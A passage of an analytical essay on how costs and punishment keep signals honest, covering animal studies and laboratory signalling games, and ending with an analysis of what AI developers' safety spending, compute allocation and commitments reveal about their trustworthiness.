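| A (bluff) | Suffers an immediate attack: −12 | Rival flees: 10 | −1 |

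Bluffing fails because strong birds mistake the bluffer for an equal and attack it. Attacking an equal is in their own interest, since an even chance of winning 10 is worth 5, more than the 3 that a fight costs.

This model has the arbitrary signals and self-sustaining enforcement that Lachmann and colleagues asked for, but only for contests, where testing a rival is part of competing with it. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024) divides contests into display, light physical contact and fighting, and assumes that rivals assess each other at every stage. Elsewhere, checking is often a separate task. For example, an employer who suspects that an applicant invented a degree has to spend time finding out.

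Even in contests, the deterrent depends on how many rivals are strong. With the figures above, bluffing is worthwhile if fewer than 40% of them are. *When honesty and cheating pay off* cites cases of bluffing among mantis shrimps, fiddler crabs and American goldfinches.

Making display A itself costly would not help in Hurd's model. Strong birds have less to gain from avoiding a fight, because they can win the seeds by force. If display A became costly enough, they would switch to the cheap display and fight off any weak rivals that failed to flee. Display A could then signal only weakness, the reverse of what the handicap principle predicts.

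Punishing liars can also directly benefit the punisher. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength. The winner of a fight took some of the loser's resources, and took more if the loser had signalled falsely. For example, a winner from the top caste took 75% from an honest loser and everything from a liar. At the start, 85% of agents were liars, but after two million encounters lying had almost disappeared.

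When Clark and Kimbrough halved the settings, about a third of the top caste were still lying at the end. When they cut the settings to a tenth, lying in the top caste did not decline. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of punishment, because the changes also reduced agents' starting resources and the cost of fleeing. Under the rules, lying may have lasted longest in the top caste because agents suffer for lying only when they lose, and top-caste agents lose only to each other.

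A group can also pay its punishers. In one model in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, cooperators automatically make small payments to anyone they recognise as a punisher, for example by a uniform. Taxes can fund punishers too, so no individual victim has to bear the whole cost of enforcement.

The idea that punishers earn their reward later has less support. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* considers two ways this might happen. The offender might treat the punisher better in future, but experiments seldom find this. Or punishers might gain a good reputation and attract partners, but they did not compete for partners in the paper's experiment. People still often punish cheats who haven't harmed them and whom they don't expect to meet again.

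### Repeated dealings and reputation

The simplest punishment is to stop believing the signaller. Rich and Zollman showed that this can keep a free signal honest even if the receiver never detects a lie. Suppose a chick is hungry on 30% of days. The parent cannot see hunger but knows how often the chick begs. The parent feeds the chick on request if it begs on at most 30% of days, and ignores it if it begs more often.

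The chick now has a limited number of requests that the parent will believe. If it begs when well fed, it uses up a request that could have brought a more valuable meal on a hungry day. That loss is the cost of cheating, and because of it the chick does best to beg only when hungry, even if begging itself costs nothing. Earlier models of repeated signalling had assumed that the receiver finds out afterwards whether each signal was true. Rich and Zollman's result is an exception to the 2001 prediction, because the signal is free even though the chick's and parent's interests conflict and the parent cannot check any single claim.

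The limit has to match the chick's actual needs. A chick that is hungry on 30% of days will also beg on one well-fed day in seven if the parent tolerates begging on 40% of days. If the parent tolerates only 15%, the chick can ask for food on only half of its hungry days. In Rich and Zollman's basic model, the parent knows the chick's exact rate of begging, but a real parent would have to judge from a limited number of days. If hunger strikes at random, the same chick will be hungry on more than six days out of 20 about 39% of the time, so a parent that strictly enforced a 30% limit would often refuse an honest chick.

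Repeated interaction does not deter a signaller who will never meet the same receiver again, but reputation can if receivers talk to each other. A dealer who cheats one buyer may then lose many others. Lachmann and colleagues noted that language makes it much easier for receivers to share information about cheats, so speech helps to create the penalties that keep speakers honest. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes gossip as a low-cost form of punishment, though gossipers run some risk if the target learns who has been talking.

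But gossip can be false. A dealer may spread a rumour that an honest competitor cheats, or friends may cover for a liar. In the enforcement condition, slander raises f, the risk to honest signallers, and cover-ups lower d, the chance of detection. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* points out that almost all models and experiments assume honest gossip. Most of the experiments tested only the threat of gossip or gave participants no reason to lie. They show that accurate gossip can promote cooperation, but provide little evidence about how well reputation works when people gain from slander. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* examines two possible safeguards, cross-checking and social bonds.

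### Signallers with nothing left to lose

A penalty cannot take more than the signaller has. If a lie is worth 100 and the liar has only 400 to lose, the chance of detection must be above one in four to deter the lie, however large the official penalty. If the liar has less than 100 to lose and keeps the gain, even certain detection is not enough. Similarly, the threat of lost business fails against a trader who is about to retire, because the trader has little future business to lose.

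Biologists call the animal version, in which dying animals put more into their sexual signals, *terminal investment*. Számadó and colleagues report that many but not all studies support this idea. One model they cite suggests that it benefits the animal only when death is imminent.

Poverty might have a similar effect. Barker and colleagues suggest that people with few resources may prefer signals that put something at risk, because they cannot afford ones that require spending. They consider the opposite equally possible, since wealthier people can more easily absorb a loss. Either way, a larger penalty does not deter someone who could not pay the smaller one. Receivers can still protect themselves by checking a claim before they act on it, so that the liar gains nothing.

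## Evidence from animals and laboratory games

Honest signallers seldom incur the cost of cheating, so researchers have to create cheats to measure it. They can put a false signal on an animal and record how others treat it, or set the cost of each signal in a game and see which signals the players choose.

### What the costs of honest signals can show

Measurements of honest signallers' costs can refute Zahavi's claim that all reliable signals are costly, but they can't show what deters cheats. Most of the measurements that Számadó and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper count against Zahavi. Studies of begging nestlings, peacocks' trains and bowerbirds' displays failed to find the costs that the handicap principle predicts. But each kind of measurement covers only part of the cost. Measuring the energy a chick uses to beg leaves out the danger from hawks it may attract, and testing how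 well a peacock walks or takes off leaves out what it takes to grow the train. A study of a lizard came closer to measuring fitness, because it looked for a loss of survival, and it found no such loss. Grafen's warning about comparing males of different quality applies even to that result.

These measurements would be better used to test whether costlier signals are more reliable. Számadó and colleagues report no evidence that they are, and the 2001 result gives no reason to expect such a pattern. But biologists may not have measured cost and reliability together often enough to find one. According to Webster (2018), research has also concentrated on the costs of producing signals and given less attention to social costs, which include attacks on cheats.

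In 1982, Malte Andersson shortened the long tails of some male widowbirds and lengthened those of others. Females preferred the males with lengthened tails, although the males themselves were no better than before. The experiment in effect measured the gain from a false signal, which comparing natural tails could not do. Számadó and colleagues take the result as evidence that long tails are a beneficial investment and not a wasteful handicap. But the males did not have to grow the extra feathers, so the experiment could not show what a weak male would lose by growing such a tail himself.

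### A signalling game with 196 students

In a laboratory game, the experimenter can set all the costs. Szabolcs Számadó, Flóra Samu and Károly Takács did so in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) to test whether honesty depends on the cost to honest signallers or on how costs differ between types. Between January 2018 and January 2019, 196 students in Budapest played the two-type game on computers. In each round, half the players were signallers and half were receivers, and half the signallers were high types. Each signaller sent one of two signals to a receiver, who saw the signal but not the signaller's type and then either gave the signaller a resource or refused.

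A signaller earned 1,200 forints by getting the resource. A receiver earned the same by giving it to a high type or refusing it to a low type. The players then learned the signaller's type and whether the decision had been right, and the computer assigned new roles and partners. The types were labelled blue and yellow rather than high and low quality, and the signals were typographical symbols, so the students had to work out what each signal meant.

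Each group played three of nine treatments for 20 rounds each. Students received 1,000 forints for turning up, plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round. The table gives the cost of the weak signal and then of the strong signal, in forints. A negative cost is a payment to the signaller.

| Extra cost of the strong signal | Low type | High type, if honesty earns 100 | High type, if honesty is free | High type, if honesty costs 100 |
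|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | −100 / −100 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| 1,500 for both types | 0 / 1,500 | −1,600 / −100 | −1,500 / 0 | −1,400 / 100 |
| 1,500 for low types, 200 for high types | 0 / 1,500 | −300 / −100 | −200 / 0 | −100 / 100 |

An honest high type sends the strong signal, so the last three columns differ in equilibrium cost. The rows differ in how much more the strong signal costs than the weak one. Only the bottom row satisfies the two-type condition for honesty, because the extra cost is more than the prize of 1,200 for low types (1,500) and less than the prize for high types (200). If the strong signal costs both types an extra 1,500, neither should send it, and if it costs nothing extra, nothing deters low types from copying high types.

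Számadó, Samu and Takács read the handicap principle very strictly, as predicting honesty wherever honest high types pay 100 forints, whatever the low types pay. Grafen's version also requires the signal to cost low types more, so it predicts honesty in only one of the nine treatments. The view that the cost of cheating matters predicts honesty in all three treatments in the bottom row.

The results are averages over all rounds, and a coin toss would score about 50% throughout.

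| Treatments | Signals that matched the signaller's type | Decisions that followed the signal | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Equal extra costs | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Different extra costs | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| Honesty earns 100 | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| Honesty is free | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| Honesty costs 100 | 60% | 57% | 52% |

The extra costs made a large difference to honesty, while the equilibrium cost made hardly any. If the equilibrium cost had no effect, differences as large as those between 57% and 60% would still arise by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.09). Honesty was highest in a treatment where honest high types earned 100 forints from their signal, so signals don't have to be costly at equilibrium to be honest.

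The experiment is less informative about large equilibrium costs, because it varied them by only 200 forints, a sixth of the prize. It also had no high type like Hurd's bird with the useful long tail, which would send the strong signal even if nobody responded. High types who earned 100 forints from the strong signal could have earned 300 from the weak one, so honesty still cost them 200 forints.

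Honesty rose from 56% in the middle row to 71% in the bottom row, but a higher cost of cheating cannot explain the rise, because low types faced the same extra cost of 1,500 forints in both rows. The difference was that high types could afford the strong signal in the bottom row but not in the middle row. Seeing the effect of making cheating expensive requires comparing the bottom row with the top row, where honesty was 49%.

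That comparison is complicated because, when both signals cost the same, nothing suggests which should mean "high type". Different groups of students settled on opposite meanings, which cancelled out in the average. After Számadó, Samu and Takács relabelled the signals to fit each group's usage, high and low types did differ in the signals they sent. But relabelling after the fact would produce some difference even if choices were random, and receivers in these treatments decided no better than chance. A cleaner test would keep the high type's extra cost at 200 forints and raise the low type's in steps from below 1,200 to above it.

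Even in the bottom row, honesty fell well short of 100%, mostly because high types often sent the weak signal. In the last rounds, more than 90% of low types sent the weak signal, but only about 65% of high types sent the strong one. Receivers gave the resource after 80% of strong signals and 36% of weak ones, so a strong signal raised a signaller's expected earnings by about 530 forints before its cost. A high type paid an extra 200 for it and came out 330 ahead, while a low type paid an extra 1,500 and lost 970. The loss from lying was much larger and more obvious than the gain from honesty, which may explain why high types were honest less often.

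Receivers in these treatments were right 58% of the time, but would have been right 71% of the time if they had always followed the signals. Their main error was giving the resource too often after weak signals, most of which came from low types.

Some students tried to be honest at their own expense. When the strong signal cost an extra 1,500 forints for both types, high types still sent it more often than low types. Receivers rewarded 79% of strong signals and 52% of weak ones, which made a strong signal worth only about 330 forints. Számadó, Samu and Takács suggest that switching roles gave players a reason to build an honest system, since it would benefit them as receivers and as high types. They also mention a general human tendency to tell the truth, found in experiments on lying about dice rolls. Either would make people more honest than would be expected from the costs alone.

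The experiment's most important omission is punishment by receivers. The computer charged low types 1,500 forints for a strong signal whether or not the receiver believed it, so the charge resembled the cost of growing a peacock's train more than an attack by a rival. Receivers learned the truth after each round but could not fine a liar, and because the computer kept changing partners, they could not refuse to deal with that liar again. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a cost of cheating that somebody else enforces, but not that receivers would enforce one themselves.

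All of its treatments also set the cost of cheating either at zero or above the prize, so none of them tested the range in which theory predicts a hybrid equilibrium. Hannah Rubin and colleagues had examined that range in a 2020 experiment. According to Számadó, Samu and Takács, partly informative communication developed in that experiment even though signallers and receivers wanted different things.

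### Blue jays that could lie

Trained animals can play such games too. In *Why not lie?* (2014), Polnaszek and Stephens tested whether costs keep blue jays honest. They put pairs of birds, a sender and a receiver, in adjacent cages. Lights visible only to the sender showed which of two states the game was in, and the sender signalled a state by hopping onto one of two perches. The receiver saw the sender's choice, then picked a perch of its own and earned food if its choice matched the true state.

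In one version, the sender earned food on the same terms, so the birds' interests coincided. In the other, the sender did best if the receiver always made the same choice, whatever the lights showed. Polnaszek and Stephens also varied the cost of signalling by making the sender fly back and forth between perches before it could use the one that served as a signal.

Senders were honest whatever the signal cost when the birds' interests coincided. When their interests conflicted, senders often lied if the cost was low, and lied much less if it was high. Receivers relied more on signals that were more reliable. Polnaszek and Stephens concluded that costs enforce honesty and took this as support for the handicap principle.

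In *Why does costly signalling evolve?* (2015), Számadó and Penn praised the experiment but rejected that conclusion. Their main objection was that the flights cost a sender the same whether its signal was true or false, so Polnaszek and Stephens could not raise the cost of lying without also raising the cost of honesty.

The model behind the experiment makes this clear. A sender gains 1 from being believed when the signal is true and a smaller amount, g, when it is false. If c is the cost of the flights in either case, senders are honest when

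g < c < 1

If g is 0.6, for instance, the flights must cost more than 0.6 to deter lies, and an honest bird then loses more than 0.6 of its gain of 1. But if only birds that signalled falsely had to fly, lies would be deterred at no cost to honest birds. Godfray's model of begging has the same feature.

Számadó and Penn also point out that the experiment contradicts Zahavi in two ways. Honest signals did not need a cost when interests coincided, and the receivers could not see the flights, whereas Zahavi thought that receivers had to perceive the waste. These are good arguments against the handicap principle as a universal rule, but they do not weaken the finding that jays lie less when lying costs more.

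They also suggest, less convincingly, that the jays' signals behaved more like an *index*, a signal that a physical constraint makes impossible to fake. The cost was unavoidable, but the jays could still fake their signals, and often did when the cost of faking was low.

It is also unclear how much trained birds can reveal about evolution, because the jays learned within their own lifetimes to respond to lights, perches and food pellets. Nobody knows whether hopping onto a perch is a signal among wild jays. Számadó and Penn therefore regard the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that a cost already in place can make animals honest, but not how such costs evolve. In *Why are signals reliable?*, Polnaszek and Stephens (2015) took a more limited position on the handicap principle than in their first paper, writing that costs can be necessary for honesty but are not always.

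### Dyed sparrows and painted wasps

An experimenter imposed the costs on the students and the jays. To test whether receivers impose such costs themselves, researchers have disguised weak animals as strong ones with paint or dye, which spares the animals the cost of growing the signal. If a disguised animal fares worse than one with harmless paint, the difference must come from how others treat it or how it reacts to them.

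The best-known example is Sievert Rohwer's work on Harris's sparrows in the 1970s. These North American birds winter in flocks, where those with more black on the head and throat tend to dominate paler ones. When Rohwer dyed pale birds black, they did not rise in rank, and the dominant birds persecuted them.

In a follow-up, Sievert and Frank Rohwer gave some low-ranking birds testosterone, which made them more aggressive. Birds given both dye and testosterone rose in rank, but rivals did not give way to birds given testosterone alone. Dye alone made birds look dominant but did not raise their rank, because other birds challenged them and they did not act dominant.

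This supports the idea that sparrows check a signal that is easy to produce and make a false one costly. But if a low-ranking bird can rise by looking and acting dominant, something must usually stop it from doing both. A weak bird that fights often may get hurt, or may use up energy it needs to survive the winter. The experiment was too short to settle this.

Signalling in paper wasps seems to work similarly. Clark and Kimbrough write that more aggressive *Polistes dominula* females have broken black patterns on their faces, while less aggressive ones have a single mark or none. Wasps can see the difference between these patterns, and a researcher can use paint to make a meek wasp look aggressive. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale reported in 2004 that rivals keep this signal honest. In 2010 Tibbetts and Amanda Izzo found that a mismatch between a wasp's signal and its behaviour provokes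 punishment, much as the Rohwers' results suggest for sparrows.

Other researchers have had trouble confirming that the wasps' faces signal status. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues cite several papers that challenge the finding and say these raise doubts about how general it is. The signal may work in some populations and not in others. Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues later studied geographic variation in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* (2011). Their co-author Laura Beani had also co-written one of the critical papers.

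### A cichlid and its reflection

In *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* (2017), Judith Bachmann and colleagues ran a more controlled test on the Princess of Burundi cichlid, a fish that lives in groups with a strict hierarchy. It has a black horizontal stripe on its face, which it can darken or fade within seconds by moving pigment inside its cells. This takes so little effort that the effort is unlikely to be what keeps the signal honest.

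They first staged 20 fights between fish of the same sex and similar size. The stripe's darkness at the start did not predict the winner, but by the end, winners had dark stripes and losers had pale ones. The stripe therefore shows whether a fish is currently willing to fight, not how strong it is.

Next, Bachmann and colleagues artificially darkened or paled the stripe, or applied a sham treatment that left it unchanged, and showed each fish its reflection in a mirror. Cichlids treat their reflection as a rival. Because that rival is always exactly the viewer's size, differences in strength could not affect the result. The possible explanations of honesty led to different predictions:

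- If the stripe does not matter to rivals, all three treatments should provoke the same aggression.
- If a dark stripe is a handicap or an index of strength, rivals should respect it, so fish should attack pale stripes most and dark ones least.
- If rivals punish false signals, fish should attack darkened stripes more than unchanged ones, and perhaps paled stripes as well.

Fish attacked darkened stripes the most and unchanged ones the least, with paled stripes in between. They waited about 1.7 times as long to attack an unchanged stripe as a darkened one. They also seemed to attack paled stripes slightly sooner than unchanged ones, but that difference could be due to chance. The ranking fits punishment and is hard to explain if a dark stripe is a handicap, since a handicap should have kept rivals away.

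It is less clear that the fish were reacting to dishonesty. The treatments made stripes darker or paler than any natural stripe in the comparison, so the fish may have attacked because the face was unfamiliar. A reflection also fights exactly as hard as the fish in front of it, so a dark stripe, which signals willingness to fight, is arguably honest on the reflection of an attacking fish. A live rival with a darkened stripe and no wish to fight would have been a better test of the response to cheating, but it would have reintroduced the differences between individuals that the mirror removed.

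Bachmann and colleagues counted attacks, which are a cost of a false signal, but did not measure what a fish gains when a rival believes its bluff and retreats. The widowbird experiment measured the gain from a false signal but not the cost of growing one. A direct test of the condition for honesty would have to measure both the gain and the loss in the same animals, preferably in terms of survival or offspring.

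### Doubts about the house sparrow's patch

Experiments with cheats also assume that the natural signal is informative. If the size of a bird's patch is unrelated to its rank, a larger patch is not dishonest, and attacks on birds with larger patches do not enforce honesty. Patch size may be unrelated to rank in house sparrows.

In the 2018 meta-analysis, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues estimated the average association between patch size and dominance at 0.23, on a scale where about 0.3 counts as medium. Plausible values ranged from just below zero to 0.45. If the true value is 0.23, patch size accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank, so it would be a poor guide for a sparrow deciding whether to fight.

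The average correlation was about 0.4 in published studies and slightly below zero in unpublished ones. Published correlations had also shrunk over the years. Some researchers with unpublished data had never tested the association, so disappointing results don't explain all of the missing publications. But small studies with striking results are probably easier to publish, and most of these studies were very small, with half of the estimates coming from groups of six birds or fewer. If the true correlation were 0.2, a typical published test would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting it.

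The patch might still matter in conditions that these studies tested poorly. It should be most useful among strangers, who have no other way to judge each other, but researchers have to watch birds interact many times to rank them reliably, and by then the birds are no longer strangers. Sixteen of the 19 studies also used captive birds. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues found no clear effect of season or of whether flocks were mixed-sex or all male, but they had too little data to rule such effects out.

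Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues found only two experiments that had tested status signalling in house sparrows by manipulation, and both were inconclusive. They suspect that *regression to the mean* affected the results. A bird with an unusually large patch one year tends to have a more ordinary one the next, even if no rival attacks it, so a researcher can mistake this change for the effect of punishment.

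None of this counts directly against Rohwer's results, which come from a different species, Harris's sparrow. An earlier analysis across many bird species found a positive association between plumage and status that remained after correcting for the decline over time. But it did not include unpublished data, which greatly reduced the average for house sparrows.

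## What spending on AI safety shows about a developer

A company that develops advanced AI usually knows better than outsiders whether it would put safety first when that is expensive, for example by holding back a profitable model that might be dangerous. Governments, customers and job applicants would like to know this. In signalling terms, the developer is the signaller, its willingness to put safety first is its quality, and its spending on safety is one possible signal.

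The 2001 proof that honest signals can be almost free did not show that costly signals are uninformative, so it doesn't follow that a large safety budget is weak evidence of trustworthiness. Buyers in the car market could trust the road test but not the advertisement, although both cost an honest dealer the same.

### The missing premise

The inference also requires that careless developers give up about as much as trustworthy ones to fund the same safety budget. The budget would then resemble the advertisement.

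A developer's sacrifice is the money it spends on safety minus the value of any benefits other than being trusted. Safety research can improve products, which benefits either type of developer. But a trustworthy developer also values safety for its own sake, so it sacrifices less by spending the same amount. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. Being trusted is worth 500 to either type, and observers trust only developers that spend at least the amount in the first column.

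| Safety budget | Earned back through better products | Careless developer's sacrifice | Worth of the added safety to a trustworthy developer | Trustworthy developer's sacrifice | Who spends this much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 200 | −100 | Both |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 300 | 100 | Both |
| 1,500 | 700 | 800 | 450 | 350 | Trustworthy only |
| 2,500 | 800 | 1,700 | 500 | 1,200 | Neither |

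Only the budget of 1,500 distinguishes the two types, because no other budget meets the two-type condition for honesty. Even with nobody watching, a trustworthy developer would spend 500, much as Hurd's insect-catching bird would grow a long tail. Observers still can't infer a developer's type from a budget of 500, because a careless developer will copy it. They need to know how far a budget exceeds what it earns back, which is much harder to find out than the budget itself.

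### How far a budget should raise trust

Real developers differ in wealth and circumstances, so some trustworthy developers and some careless ones will have large safety budgets, but such budgets will be more common in one group than in the other. An observer who sees a large budget should use Bayes' rule to update the odds that the developer is trustworthy, multiplying the prior odds by the share of trustworthy developers with large budgets divided by the share of careless developers with them.

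Suppose the observer starts from even odds. The percentages of developers in this table are again invented.

| Signal | Trustworthy developers that send it | Careless developers that send it | Trust if the signal is present | Trust if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large safety budget | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Claim that is risky to fake | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| The same claim if faking it is safe | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

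Trustworthy developers behave the same way in every row, so the differences in trust come entirely from how often careless developers send the signal. In the second row the claim is much better evidence than the budget, but in the third it is worthless. An observer who prefers claims to budgets therefore relies on something to make false claims costly.

With these figures, a missing budget is more informative than a large one, because it lowers trust by 17 percentage points while a large budget raises it by only 7. This could well be true of real developers, because even a well-intentioned company would struggle to find out that a model was dangerous if it had hardly any safety staff.

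Weak signals can add up if they are independent. Three independent signals, each as informative as the budget, would together raise trust from 50% to 70%. But the number of safety researchers, the computing power they use and the papers they publish largely reflect one budget, so an observer who counts them as three signals will become too confident.

### Why careless developers might spend as much

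The leading developers can afford large safety budgets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, examined the document that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed before selling shares to the public. He puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its cash at about $131 billion, so an extra $1 billion for safety would take less than 1% of its cash. A careless company with as much money would still rather keep the billion, but it also has more customers to win by appearing trustworthy. If the gain from being trusted grows with the size of the business, a safety budget that once deterred imitators may no longer do so.

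Some of that gain comes from publicity. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company has tried to start a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be safe (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). If it succeeds, careless rivals will spend more on safety to keep up. That may make the public safer, but safety budgets will become less useful for telling careful developers from careless ones.

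Safety work can also pay for itself. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) states that the company's safety research has both a public benefit and "for-profit value". A business customer, for instance, will pay more for a model that reliably follows instructions. The more of this research a developer would fund for commercial reasons, the less its safety budget shows about its priorities.

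It is also unclear what counts as safety. A safety budget could include or leave out teaching a model to follow instructions, testing whether it can help build weapons, and protecting its code from thieves. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a framework for judging developers' signals of good intent, lists "fakeability" among its considerations, meaning how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Safety spending is easy to fake when developers define the categories themselves, because they can raise the total by relabelling projects. According to Tech Brew, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

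A reputation for safety can have political costs as well as financial ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its stance on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation. But critics of that stance would presumably attack any company that adopted it, sincere or not. Such a cost separates careful developers from careless ones only if the careless ones value a safety reputation less.

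### Where careless developers would sacrifice more

The premise is weaker for computing power, or *compute*, than for money. Developers train and run models on specialised chips, and while chips are running safety experiments, they can't be used to build the next model. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute and will need more. In his reading of its filing, Anthropic makes AI that helps to build better AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. In such a race, diverting chips to safety is a greater sacrifice for a developer that cares only about winning than for one that also values what the experiments find.

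Giving safety research a large share of scarce compute should be better evidence of a developer's commitment to safety than giving it the same value in cash, provided the experiments do not mainly improve products. The evidence is strongest when the developer is close behind a rival or barely ahead. A developer with spare chips gives up little by letting its safety researchers use them.

Mowshowitz also criticises the filing for playing down Anthropic's willingness to "pay real costs for safety", and notes that the company does not intend to slow down alone. A company that tells the public it would sacrifice profit for safety may win customers, but telling prospective shareholders the same may lower its share price. The statement to shareholders costs more to make, so it is potentially the better signal. However, lawyers and bankers shape such filings, and a cautious tone may reflect their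 habits more than the company's priorities.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This legal form allows the company to sacrifice profit for safety. Observers want to know whether it would do so in a close race, but that quality is hidden from them.

Some people who know developers' safety work well are not reassured by it. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. They may have discounted Anthropic's safety spending, or counted it in the company's favour but given more weight to its efforts to build more powerful AI. Adler's remark is hearsay about a group he chose, so it is weak evidence of what informed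 observers generally think.

Safety spending can be useful even if it reveals nothing about the developer. A careless developer that tests its models thoroughly for publicity may still find a dangerous flaw and fix it. A regulator who wants fewer accidents should therefore welcome the spending rather than discourage it as a poor signal. The regulator then needs to know how much safer the money made the systems. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's public-benefit disclosures describe effort rather than results.

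The premise is plausible for a rich developer's routine safety budget, particularly where the work also helps sell products. It is much less plausible when the developer gives up scarce compute, accepts long delays or abandons products. Routine safety spending is therefore weak evidence, but drawing the same conclusion about these larger sacrifices would require knowing what the developer gave up.

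### Sunk costs and tied hands

Scholars of international relations have studied a similar problem. A leader who threatens to defend an ally may or may not mean it, and a rival wants to know which. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make such a threat believable:

- A leader *sinks costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. The money is gone whether or not the leader later fights.
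- A leader *ties hands* by making a public commitment that would be costly to break, for instance because voters punish leaders who back down. A leader who keeps the commitment does not pay this cost.

Mobilising troops costs a bluffer about as much as it costs a sincere leader, so it distinguishes them only if the sincere leader has more to gain. A commitment that ties a leader's hands can combine a high cost of cheating with a low equilibrium cost, because only leaders who break their word incur the penalty.

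In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff at equilibrium with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war because a leader who cannot back down may end up fighting a war that both sides wanted to avoid. A developer that ties its hands takes a comparable risk. If it promises to stop work at a certain level of danger and its rivals carry on, it has to break its promise or leave the field to companies that may be less careful.

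Sunk costs also leave later incentives unchanged. A billion dollars spent on safety last year does not make it cheaper to hold back a model this year. At best, the spending shows that the developer already cared about safety. Most observers ultimately want developers to behave well, and even an indifferent developer may do so if it would lose a lot by breaking a commitment.

Spending on safety can also tie a developer's hands a little, because the safety researchers it hires are potential witnesses who can resign and say why if the company neglects their work. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and, as Nolan reports, joined protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A careless developer runs a greater risk of such departures, so hiring independent-minded researchers may be better evidence of care than spending the same amount on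 equipment.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost. *Instalment costs* fall due later whatever the signaller does, while *reducible costs* come at the start but can be partly recovered, depending on what the signaller does next. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made signals more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. But receivers can be wrong about which signals to believe. If a small, recoverable investment in safety is enough to convince people, careless developers have good reason to make one.

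The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this work to AI in October 2023. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* considers how governments and companies can reveal their own intentions about AI and assess those of others. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. Taken literally, this definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, but CSET uses all four mechanisms.

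| Kind of cost | When the signaller pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No | Building facilities to test AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only those who break their word pay | Publicly committing to test models |
| Instalment | Later | No | Continuing to verify AI systems over time |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes: the signaller can recover some of it | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

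One of CSET's cases is Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET treated the lost opportunity as an instalment cost and contrasted the delay with the corner-cutting that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seemed to provoke. (Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time.)

A delay of this kind is probably better evidence than a budget, because a developer intent on winning would find it especially painful. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is holding a product back or hasn't finished it, and a company that is late for ordinary reasons can claim it is being cautious. Delay also costs a sincere developer revenue, whereas promising restraint costs it nothing until it has to keep the promise. CSET acknowledges that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and that making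 them clearer may conflict with privacy and security.

### What the available figures measure

Public figures on safety spending are scarce, and the available ones measure different things. Staff numbers depend on how a company organises its teams. Nolan reports that Anthropic began as a group of researchers concerned mainly with safety and now has more than 5,000 employees across all roles, from engineering to sales. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* describes how OpenAI moved the researchers of one safety team into its wider research arm in 2024. A count of staff on dedicated safety teams would no longer include those researchers, even if they all continued the same work.

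Headcounts also leave out work done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A small safety team with many AI agents could now do more than a larger team without them.

Publications are easier to count than spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the titles and dates of developers' research outputs and used a language model to estimate the probability that each concerned safety, capabilities or something else. It then estimated how the safety share of each company's publications changed over time. The method takes few resources and anyone can repeat it, but titles are a poor guide to how much work went into a paper.

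Comparisons between companies are harder still. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* warns against taking the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two leading developers at face value, because DeepMind's figures come from an index of papers and those for OpenAI and Anthropic from posts on their websites. The index probably gives a better idea of how researchers spend their time. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research, so safety may make up a much larger share of their published research than of all the research they do.

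Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) independently estimates how five leading developers divide their compute among research, training and inference (running finished models for users). These categories don't separate safety work from capabilities work, since a safety experiment and an experiment to make a model more capable are both research. Anthropic measures how it allocates its own compute, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can monitor such figures. That would make it riskier to relabel capabilities work as safety work, as long as the evaluators can also question the categories.

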